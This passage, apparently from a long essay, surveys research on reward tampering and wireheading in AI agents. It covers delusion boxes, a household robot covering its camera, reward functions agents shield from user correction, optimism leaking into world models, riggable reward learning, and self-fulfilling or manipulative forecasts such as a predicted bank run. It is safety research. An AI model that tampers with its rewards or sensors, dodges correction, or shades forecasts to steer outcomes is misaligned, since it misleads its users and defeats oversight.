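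*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes this attack with a cleaning agent much like the robot. It adds a more durable version, in which an agent that can rewrite its updating code makes every later observation count as evidence of a clean room. A single edit to the belief would last only until the next update if the world model recalculated the belief from the full record.

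Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates perfectly would have any reason to do this. For the robot, the answer depends on how its designers interpret "later belief". If the planner calculates what its present updating rule would conclude from the full list of actions, including the edit, the result is that the room is dirty, and the edit scores −0.05. This interpretation is equivalent to the prediction rule. If the planner instead forecasts the contents of a memory cell, the edit scores 0.95, no matter how good the updating rule was before the robot replaced its output.

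They also ran experiments with a planner that approximates AIXI in small grid worlds. Each world has a dispenser that gives reward and a blue tile that corrupts one of the agent's parts. In one version, stepping on the tile sets the reward to about 10^16. In others, it makes the reward function give the maximum for every state, or makes the agent see gold wherever it goes. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to step on the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently did. Because the experimenters put the tile there, the results show what such a planner does when it has an opportunity to tamper, but give very little evidence about how often such opportunities come up. None of the versions let the agent edit its beliefs.

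### The delusion box

A picture over the lens fools only one sensor. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a device that gives an agent complete control over its inputs. With their delusion box, every action has two halves. One half goes out to the world as usual. The other is a small program d, which the box applies to whatever the world sends back, so that the agent receives

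o = d(oₑ)

where oₑ is the observation it would otherwise have had. The program starts out passing everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they maximize and in how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent gets its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace this number with 1 forever. It has to learn first that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau calculate how sure it needs to be. Let p be its probability that there is a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most p r̄ + (1 − p), where the last term generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

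p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For an agent that expects 0.7 from honest work, this is about 77%. The general idea was older. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. But its goal is a condition on its observations, so it can satisfy the goal by having the box display the right sequence. If the display takes two steps and the real task takes five, the agent will prefer the box whenever it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than 1 in 8.

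The prediction-seeking agent is judged by how accurately it predicts its next observation. The world is complicated and hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to replace its observations of the world with something simple and predictable. Of the four agents, this one is the most like a world model that chooses its own actions.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Output that it programmed itself rules out very little, so it has a reason not to use the box. Ring and Orseau claim only that an idealized version, which already knows the true environment, will not use the box "consistently", which leaves open occasional use.

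Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent's perfect reward now lasts only as long as its program stays intact. They argue that, in a simplified case, this agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. It can still see dangers, because it needs to fake only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can't see dangers. A robot with a faked reward might therefore defend the arrangement rather than sit still and do no harm.

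Ring and Orseau call their results "statements", support them with "arguments", and do not claim to have proved all of them. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This seems a poor choice for most purposes, because an agent that wants knowledge has no particular interest in a clean living room and might run harmful experiments like the one in Manheim's self-driving car example.

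### Judging the future by present values

Daniel Dewey proposed a different remedy in the same year, which Demski and Garrabrant explain by imagining a box that issues rewards. If an agent's task is to get high numbers out of the box, it has a reason to break into the box. If the agent instead uses the box now to score the outcomes it expects from each plan, the plan to break in gets a low score. Dewey calls the second kind of agent an observation-utility maximizer.

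For the household robot, the box is the evaluator. If the robot considers rewiring the evaluator to always output 10, a planner that forecasts the evaluator's future output gives this plan a 10. An observation-utility planner instead has the current evaluator score the views of the room it expects to see. Those views show crumbs, so the plan scores low. Demski and Garrabrant were struck by how completely this works. It removes the agent's motive to seize its reward, whereas other safeguards leave an advanced agent working against them.

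But only the motive to tamper with the evaluator disappears. The robot still has a motive to tamper with its camera, because if it covers the lens, the expected views show a clean room and today's evaluator gives them a high score. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is the clearest example, since it uses the delusion box even though its utility function is fixed from the start. An observation-utility agent can avoid this kind of tampering if its utility function also depends on its actions, but then someone has to write a function that recognizes every action that corrupts the evidence.

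Dewey's agents can also be unsure of their own utility function. *Value learners & wireheading* describes the rule. The agent considers each future history h of actions and observations, and for each one asks what it would then have learned about the right utility function. In symbols, it chooses the action that maximizes

Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over candidate utility functions U. The term P(U | h) is a fixed rule for interpreting evidence. Overwriting a memory cell does not change what the history implies under that rule, so the agent gains nothing from the edit. It may still gain by changing the history. Demski and Garrabrant mention a drug that makes people want only the drug, which an agent might hand out because it makes human wishes easier to satisfy.

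Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, aimed directly at the problem with the camera. He illustrates the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight and he cannot hear them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, resting and fairly happy. He cares about how the dogs are doing according to his model of the world, and a film of happy dogs would not change that, because he would know it was a film. Similarly, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then calculates utility from the states in that model:

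u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Here q is the model that best explains the history, and z is a possible sequence of the model's internal states. For the robot, the sum is the probability that the room is clean given everything the robot has done and seen. If the history is that the robot taped a picture over the lens and then saw a clean room, this probability is 0.

Hibbard stresses that the history must include actions as well as observations, a point Shah also made years later. He demonstrates the method with two small examples and says he has not proved it for any broad class of agents. Another drawback is that the designer must define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests supplying descriptions, such as pictures of a person or a name and address, that the agent can later match to structures in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps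 looking. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot define such a utility function.

### Following the arrows

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put these proposals into a common framework. They draw causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. However capable the agent becomes, it can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has a reason, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

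In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a camera-based reward, two paths matter for the robot. The designers intended the first, in which the robot's action changes the state of the room, which changes the camera image and then the reward. In the second, the action changes how the camera relates to the room, which also changes the image and then the reward. Taping a picture in front of the camera uses this second path. They call this input tampering because it changes the reward function's input but not the function itself.

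Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can see only four squares at a time. It can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, which they compare to a little picture taped to part of the lens. The fakes move with the agent, so it earns the most reward by filling its whole view with them and then walking to the goal area.

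If an agent and its reward function share a camera, covering it makes it harder for the agent to find its way. Everitt and colleagues point out that this drawback disappears if the two have separate observations. A robot whose evaluator had its own camera could cover that camera and still see where it was going. Separating the observations as a safety measure would then strengthen the motive to tamper, unless it also put the evaluator's camera out of the robot's reach.

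Another of their examples concerns the reward function itself. The agent starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user will correct it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also flip the settings itself. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both rocks and diamonds to count in its favour and then collects everything. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to judge all future states with the current reward function. At time k the agent maximizes

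Σ R(Sₜ ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at a later time t, and Θ is the setting of the reward function at the time shown by its subscript. The agent can no longer gain by changing future settings for their own sake.

The agent still has a reason to keep its present reward function if it foresees that a different one will govern its later actions. In the example, such an agent avoids the user, so it is never corrected and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if its present reward function would keep governing its actions. This agent does not avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. Both versions judge the future by their present values, and neither flips the settings.

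### What people mean by wireheading

Many writers call some or all of this wireheading. The word goes back to an experiment by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains, and they neglected food to keep pressing it. Writers disagree about what the machine equivalent is.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word "wireheading" for direct interference with the reward signal as it enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the memory cell that holds the reward. It classifies changes to the reward function and to the function's inputs separately. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the word for an agent that rewrites the source code of its reward function. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that the delusion box is a precise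 analogy to the rat's wire for a reward-seeking agent, and a natural way to extend the word to agents without rewards.

| Source | What counts as wireheading | Does a picture over the camera count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Changing the reward signal directly | No |
| *Causal Machine Learning* | Rewriting the reward function's code | No |
| Everitt and colleagues | Tampering with the reward function's code or output | No |
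| Hibbard | Using a delusion box | Yes |
| Majha and colleagues | Corrupting rewards, observations or beliefs | Yes |

Majha and colleagues' formal definition is the broadest. They compare an agent that can affect its own parts with one that can affect only the outside world, and treat a difference in behaviour as the sign of wireheading. They admit that this may include some desirable behaviour, such as an agent improving how it collects observations. For a robot, wiping dust off its own lens would seem to count as wireheading under this definition.

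The disagreement over what "wireheading" means matters because a remedy for one kind of tampering may do nothing about another. Dewey's agents do not wirehead if the word means seizing the reward signal, but they do if it also includes covering the camera. It is safer to say what the agent changes than to say only that it wireheads.

None of these definitions covers an agent that finds an unintended way to score well without tampering with its sensors, beliefs or rewards, such as the robot that pushed the toys under the sofa. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* calls this specification gaming, and describes such an agent as caring about the real world in the wrong way, whereas an agent that tampers doesn't care about it.

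### What the prediction rule still needs

In the comments under that post, one reader argued that model-based AI solves every form of tampering. A robot that judges plans by how much rubbish it expects to remain won't destroy its camera, because it would then clean up less. Another reader objected that this depends on the robot's present values. A value function built from the language model GPT-3 might well give a high score to a plan described as typing a command and then feeling amazingly good. The first reader then specified that the value has to depend on the world-model variables that represent the state of the world. This version is the prediction rule, and the camera example supports it. The rule removes the reason to fake an image, rewrite a score or overwrite a belief, as long as the planner's predictions are correct and concern the right thing.

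The first condition brings back the problem of exploited errors. Under the prediction rule, the agent chooses the picture over cleaning if its world model gives the picture more than a 75% chance of making the room clean. No reasonable model would make that mistake about a picture, but it might make it about a cleaning fluid or an unfamiliar attachment. Hibbard acknowledges that his agents need an accurate model, and says that an agent without one will have simpler failures than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair, but a planner will meet some of these failures because it searches for high scores, as well as some by accident.

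The second condition is that the variable called "clean" tracks the room itself. The household robot learned tidiness from photographs, so its world model may instead have a variable that means "the camera shows bare carpet". If the planner uses that variable, the prediction rule gives the picture 0.95, just as the observation rule did, and changing the formula has not fixed the problem. A model trained to predict images may not separate the room from its appearance unless the difference sometimes shows up in later images.

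Everitt and colleagues make this point about agents whose reward depends on their beliefs. In the world with the fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view again, so training would favor a model that tracks the real diamonds, because it would predict future observations better. If the picture on the robot's lens could never come off and nothing else revealed the state of the floor, training on images would not favor a model that represents the floor. Even if the model does represent the floor, the evaluator must also read the model's internal numbers correctly. Otherwise the planner can look for belief states that the evaluator misreads.

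The robot also has to make decisions tomorrow, using whatever it believes then. Suppose a second way to clean the room works just as often and has a penalty of 0.19 instead of 0.2, but knocks the camera round to face the wall. If the planner scores only today's room, it picks the second way, which scores 0.71 against 0.7, and the robot starts the next day unable to see the room. This happens without any goal of self-deception, because the calculation gives no value to accurate beliefs. A planner that looks further ahead would count the dirt it will fail to notice, so it would protect its camera and its memory.

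An agent with such foresight may also have a reason to keep its present world model, even if a retrained one would be more accurate, because retraining can change how the model encodes a belief. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model encodes 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function made for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second. As with the reward function, an agent that plans as if nothing will change has no such reason, assuming its world model affects the world only through its actions. But it also has no reason to protect the model from damage. Everitt and colleagues say that, for the reward function, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to guard against accidents or to let the user make changes. The same seems to apply to the world model.

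## Training that makes the world model optimistic

Training can make a world model too optimistic without the agent choosing to mislead itself, as a trained robot does when it tapes a picture over its camera. Engineers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to lower a score called the loss. If the signal that rewards the planner for good outcomes also adjusts the world model, the world model drifts towards predicting good outcomes.

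### How reward leaks into a belief

Suppose b is the world model's probability that a certain plan will clean the room, and b* is how often the plan really does. Training for accuracy alone minimizes (b − b*)², which is lowest when b equals b*. If some of the planner's reward also reaches the world model, training minimizes

(b − b*)² − k b

where k is the strength of the leak. The slope of this expression, 2(b − b*) − k, is zero at b = b* + k/2. With a true value of 0.3 and a k of 0.4, the belief settles at 0.5. Further training won't correct it, because 0.5 is the best answer to the question the loss poses. More data won't help either if the loss averages the error over all the examples and k stays the same.

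A leak can change which plan the planner picks, because it is likely to raise beliefs more when they matter more to the score. An equal boost to every plan would leave the choice unchanged. Suppose plan A works 60% of the time and success is worth 1, while plan B works 30% of the time and success is worth 1.6. Their true values are 0.6 and 0.48. If k is 0.4 times the worth of success, the believed chance of success settles at 0.8 for plan A and 0.62 for plan B. Plan B then appears worth 0.99 and plan A 0.8, so the planner picks the worse plan even though it compared only two candidates.

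*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an extreme case. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system that learned from reward would learn not to recognize lions, even though failing to recognize one could get you eaten. The post concludes that the sensory parts of the brain don't learn from reward in this way.

### How current systems keep the signals apart

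Designers of artificial agents have mostly reached the same conclusion. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent made of three networks with separate losses. The world model learns from recorded experience to reconstruct what the agent sensed and to predict the next state and reward. The critic learns to predict the total reward to come. The actor chooses the actions and learns from runs simulated by the world model. Only the actor's loss favours high reward.

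Separate losses are not enough if the networks are connected, as they are in LeCun's design, so programmers add a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a number forward but blocks adjustments from going back. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the previous version of Dreamer, states that the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn from it.

Reward still shapes Dreamer's world model, but as something to predict. If the real reward is 0.3 and the model predicts 0.5, training pushes the prediction back down. Hafner and colleagues tested how much the agent relies on this by blocking different signals from shaping the world model's representations on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing the inputs, and less on the signals from predicting reward and value. They also found a source of optimism unrelated to leaks.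 A randomly initialized reward predictor can predict large rewards before it has learned anything. This delayed learning, so they set the predictor's output weights to zero at the start.

These experiments measured performance, not how far a leak would have inflated Dreamer's predictions. The case against accidental leaks depends on the derivation above. The measurements of reward-driven optimism come from researchers who added it on purpose.

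### Optimism on purpose

Blocking the leak leaves a pessimistic bias, because the world model's overestimates tend to get corrected but its underestimates can last indefinitely. Suppose a new brush attachment is the better way to clean the rug, but it jams the first two times the robot tries it. The world model then rates it poorly, the planner stops choosing it, and no new data arrive to correct the rating. If the model had overrated the brush, the planner would have kept using it, and the new data would soon have corrected the rating.

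Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, point out that control theorists have known about this since the 1970s, and they revive a remedy that Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982. It chooses the world model p that maximizes

α(t) J(p) + average log-likelihood of the data under p

where J(p) is the most reward an agent could expect if p were true, and t is the amount of data. This has the same form as the leaky loss, with α in the place of k. The difference is that α must shrink to zero as data accumulate, though more slowly than 1/t. The optimism then lasts long enough for the agent to try what it has neglected, and afterwards fades. Kumar and Becker proved that both the model and the policy converge on the right answer, on average over time.

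Mete and colleagues added a term of this kind to DreamerV3. A weight of 0.0001 helped, but 0.1 badly hurt performance on a pole swing-up task with rare rewards. On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play each, the average score rose from 97% of the human level to 153%. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 points of that gain, and the median score in Krull fell. The evidence for a general benefit on Atari is weak, although the method also helped on some control tasks with rare rewards, where one would expect it to help. The experiments kept α constant, so the 1982 proof does not apply to them.

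Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, go further and train the model and the policy on a single objective. Their complaint about the usual arrangement is that it trains a model to be accurate and then uses it to get reward, and a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better policy. Under their objective, the best world model is not the true one. If p(τ) is the real probability of a course of events τ, and R(τ) is its total reward, which must be positive, the best model is

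q*(τ) = p(τ) R(τ) / Σ p(τ′) R(τ′)

If a move is equally likely to lead to a reward of 1 or 3, its true average reward is 2. The best model gives these two outcomes probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so it predicts an average of 2.5.

Eysenbach and colleagues correct for this by changing the reward that the policy maximizes. For a single move, the new reward amounts to log R + log(p/q), which penalizes outcomes that the model makes too likely. The better outcome gets log 3 + log(0.5/0.75) and the worse one gets log 1 + log(0.5/0.25). Both equal log 2, the log of the true average reward, so the model's optimism no longer inflates the policy's score. Over longer runs, the corrected score can be too low but never too high. Since p is unknown, a separate network estimates the ratio by learning to distinguish real events from the model's, and the guarantee holds only if this network is optimal.

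In a small grid world where random noise pushed the agent about, the learned model predicted that the noise would push the agent towards the goal more often than it really did. The agent learned faster than one with a perfect model. In another grid, the model was too coarse to represent obstacles accurately. The agent went round them when it was trained with the correction, but tried to walk through a wall when it was trained without it.

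When Eysenbach and colleagues scaled up to simulated robots, the correction discouraged the policy from exploring and made results worse, so they removed it from the policy's reward and kept the optimistic model. In one task, the model then predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. The policies still matched a standard method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. In a drawer-opening task, their estimates of future reward were also more accurate than the standard method's. The standard method's estimates were so high that they suggested its policy was exploiting its model.

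A mildly optimistic world model can be useful, at least in a simulator, where the agent can try something, fail and start again. The argument for optimism depends on being able to start again, so it is weak for a robot deciding whether an unfamiliar cleaning fluid is safe on a wooden floor, where a mistake could do lasting damage.

### Steering what there is to learn

In all of these cases, the pressure toward optimism comes through the loss. An agent that acts while it is still learning can also bias what it learns through the evidence it collects, and stop-gradients don't prevent this. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in agents that have to learn what their users want.

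Suppose the household robot also serves drinks, and the user is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Serving tea to someone who wants it is worth 1, and serving coffee to someone who wants it is worth 0.6, because the coffee machine is slow. The robot learns by assuming that whichever drink the user names is the right one. If it asks an honest question, its expected score is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. If it asks "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?" and the user always answers "tea", its expected score is 1. The robot therefore rates the leading question higher, though half the users wanted coffee. If the wrong drink is worth nothing to them, the real average for the leading question is 0.5.

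Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) E[R | h]

is the same for every policy π. Here h is a history of actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after that history. With the honest question, the sum is half the tea function and half the coffee function. With the leading question it is all tea, so the process fails the test.

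A process is uninfluenceable, which is a stronger condition, if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. The history then serves purely as evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over possible environments μ. An uninfluenceable robot would treat the user's taste as settled before it spoke. Since the leading question gets the same answer from everyone, the probability of tea would stay at one half afterwards, and the best the robot could then expect is 0.5. It would ask the honest question.

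Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it gets rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function has a one-half chance of being selected whatever the agent does, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

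Riggable processes can lead to odder behaviour. Suppose a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1. The mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". Asking the mother subtracts 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 9 and asking the father yields 1, even though asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

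They also tested the idea in a grid of 12 squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the career recommended by the first parent it asked, and if it asked neither, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right. A second agent relied on what the mother would say if asked, and the researchers treated her answer as correct.

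| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own score | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case the ordinary agent wasted steps asking a question whose answer it could already predict. In the second it avoided asking because either parent would have told it to give up the money. In the third it asked the father only because he was nearer. Some of the other agent's advantage comes from the set-up, because the researchers judged it against the same parent it had learned from. But the experiment shows real learning algorithms rigging and avoiding their own instruction, though only in a tiny world built for the purpose.

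The second agent illustrates a general repair. An agent told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour has a reason to write them itself. If it must follow the instructions that someone would have put there had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own. But its designers have to specify in advance exactly what that hypothetical means. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers may have to choose between protecting the process from rigging and being able to correct it.

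### Mistaking an action for evidence

A world model can also become too optimistic through a mistake in reasoning, with no reward involved. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes how this happens to sequence models, such as today's language models, which learn to predict the next item in a series. People often turn such a model into an agent by training it on records of an expert at work and then letting it carry out the actions it predicts.

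In one example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained only on the expert's choices and the results learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, when the true chance is one half. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one.

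The mistake is in how the model updates its belief about θ, the location of the prize. After seeing the expert take action a, the right formula is

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

The term P(a | θ) is there because the expert's choice depended on θ. The model's own choice did not, so the term must be removed, which leaves P(θ) unchanged. Statisticians call this treating the action as an intervention and write the resulting probability as P(θ | do(a)). The model can still learn from what is in the box, but not from its own choice to open it.

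This adds a condition to Shah's advice about letting the world model observe the agent's actions. The model must treat those actions as the agent's own choices, or the record of them can itself lead to wrong predictions. The model is optimistic here because it was trained on records of a competent expert, and training on records of someone incompetent would presumably make it predict failure.

The prize-and-frog result is a calculation. Ortega and colleagues say the problem goes away if the model can see everything the expert saw, because the two formulas then give the same prediction. The same is roughly true if the model's observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. The repair also requires knowing what causes what, because certainty would be correct if choosing a box put the prize in it.

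Ortega and colleagues extend the warning to agents that choose a desired outcome and then use their model to predict what an expert who reached it would have done. Suppose the robot uses its model to predict the actions that lead to a clean room within five minutes. Most records that end that way began with a nearly clean room, so the model predicts a light dusting, however dirty the floor is.

### Why wishful thinking doesn't take over

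Human brains also have a planner and a world model, yet people don't generally believe whatever would please them. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, offers an explanation in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He describes an agent that learns from reward as a planner with desires combined with a "little demon" that rewrites those desires. The demon is an update rule with no understanding of the world or of what the desires mean. If the planner expected 10 points from an outcome and the reward was −5, the rule makes whatever the planner was thinking about less desirable.

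On this account, an agent trained by reward need not want reward. A child learns that sweets predict a pleasant signal and comes to want them. The child later learns that certain events in the brain predict the same signal. Because sweets already predict it, there is no prediction error left, so the learning rule does not create a desire for the brain events. Byrnes cites Armstrong and colleagues' paper as an example of experts talking sloppily, as if such agents plan to maximize future reward. A reader replied that the paper's analysis can still apply to agents designed to plan that way. The agents in the grid world also needed no such plan, since they learned by trial and error which questions led to reward.

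The planner and the update rule can conflict when the rule would change desires that the planner wants to keep. Byrnes doesn't mind if his taste in ice cream changes, but he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects a planner that understands its situation to sabotage the rule to protect its current desires, unless the rule has also made it want those desires to keep being updated.

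In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes argues that the brain trains its world model on prediction errors and not on reward. You might want your wallet to be full of cash, but when you open it and it isn't, your world model updates anyway. People don't spend all day reopening their wallets in hope, which he takes as a sign that keeping the two training signals separate works. Dreamer also trains its world model this way.

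The separation is incomplete because desires control what a person looks at. Someone who wants to believe that a political group is violent can't simply decide to, but they can search for news stories about violence by its members, read the top 50 and avoid thinking about how they chose them. Their world model then learns from these stories in the normal way, and they sincerely come to believe that the group is violent. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives a more ordinary example, in which people who suspect they are behind on their taxes put off checking.

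Byrnes thinks experience corrects this where mistakes are quickly painful. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they're wrong, whereas a wrong opinion about politics usually doesn't hurt the person who holds it. He bases all of this on everyday examples and a theory of the brain, and doesn't measure how much bias comes through attention and how much by other routes.

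He guesses that advanced AI will have the same weakness. If an AI can direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from, its desires can affect its beliefs, and he doubts that an AI without these abilities could do original science at a human level. The first claim follows from the argument about attention, but the second is a hunch about what future systems will need. He adds that a sufficiently capable AI would probably see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits to protect them.

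In a comment under the post, Carl Shulman suggested making accuracy the planner's own goal, for example by training it to do well in forecasting tournaments. The planner would then have a reason to look for evidence against its beliefs. This works best if someone else sets the questions, because a planner that could choose them might pick easy ones to improve its score. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent did something similar when it used the delusion box to make its observations easier to predict.

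## World models that influence what they predict

A world model can become more accurate either by fitting its predictions to the world or by making predictions that change the world into something easier to predict. Designers can't easily rule out the second inside an agent, because the planner acts on the world model's predictions.

In Garrabrant's extreme case, an epistemic part trades some accuracy for control and then destroys whatever is surprising. In the same comment, he distinguished two standards a designer might have in mind. The first is that the model should match the world, and changing the world is a valid way to meet it. The second is that the model should match the world better than any slightly altered version of the model. This comparison holds the world fixed, so changing the world gains nothing. Garrabrant thought designers would aim for the second. But at a small scale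 the two standards favour the same models, so a search for parts that meet the second may find one that is optimizing for the first.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the household robot's world model posts a forecast each morning of the chance that the living room will be dirty by evening. If the forecast is below 30%, the family take their shoes off to keep the room nice, and the chance of dirt is 5%. If it is 30% or more, they don't bother, and the chance is 60%. Let p be the forecast and f(p) the probability of dirt once the family have reacted to it. A fixed point is a forecast that is still accurate after the family have reacted, so that f(p) = p. There are two fixed points here, 0.05 and 0.6.

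Suppose the robot's makers score the forecast by squared error, counting a dirty room as 1 and a clean one as 0. If the true chance is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it remains even when the forecast is perfect. At a fixed point only the second term, p(1 − p), is left. It is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.24 for the 60% forecast, so a predictor that took the family's reaction into account would forecast 5%.

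The family would probably be pleased with this result, but they got it by luck. If the fixed points had been 0.4 and 0.98, the losses would have been 0.24 and 0.0196, and the same predictor would have made the room dirty nearly every day. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent similarly uses the delusion box to simplify what it sees.

Squared error and the logarithmic rule used to train language models are both proper scoring rules, which means that a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. This guarantee depends on the predictor having no control over the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes this, and that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956. Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the outcome it predicts.

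### When the best report is false

A predictor that can influence the outcome may do better with a report that isn't a fixed point at all. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the probability of a run becomes

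f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Squared error gives the following losses for these and two other reports.

| Reported chance of a run | True chance after the report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest loss of any report. The announcement causes a run 94.6% of the time, so it overstates the danger by about 5 percentage points. A forecast of 10% would have been accurate, and the bank would probably have survived.

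The problem extends beyond the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one where honesty is the only best response) there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other report scores better. This can happen even when the forecast's influence is dampened. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a best report between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. The formula for the loss shows why. The first term is at its lowest at an honest report, so a small change in the report adds almost nothing to it. The same change usually shifts the second term by much more, so some small departure from honesty nearly always improves the score.

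They also work out how large the shading can be. For squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the true chance is at most

slope of f × distance of the report from 1/2

Suppose the honest forecast is 30%, and each extra 10 points in the forecast raises the true chance by 2.5 points, a slope of 0.25. The best report is then 20%, which makes the true chance 27.5%. The gap of 7.5 points equals the limit, 0.25 × 0.3. With a slope of 0.4, the best report is 0%, which makes the true chance 18%.

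With two outcomes, a better scoring rule can partly fix this. If the designer knows a limit on the slope, there is a rule whose best reports are as close to the truth as the designer likes. But every such rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In the paper's illustration, a human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained on such a rule might never learn to predict well near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no rule works for every f, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the predictor's influence when that influence is small.

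Even a rule that secures near-honest reports still rewards the predictor most at either the highest or the lowest fixed point. For the bank, these are a stable business and a near-certain collapse. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) identifies a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model includes audits and assumes particular forms of influence.

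Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear functions as f. On average, the best report was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The simulation shows that the errors are not confined to contrived examples, but random functions are a poor guide to how much real forecasts influence events, and the simulated predictor knew f exactly.

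### Which predictors take account of their influence

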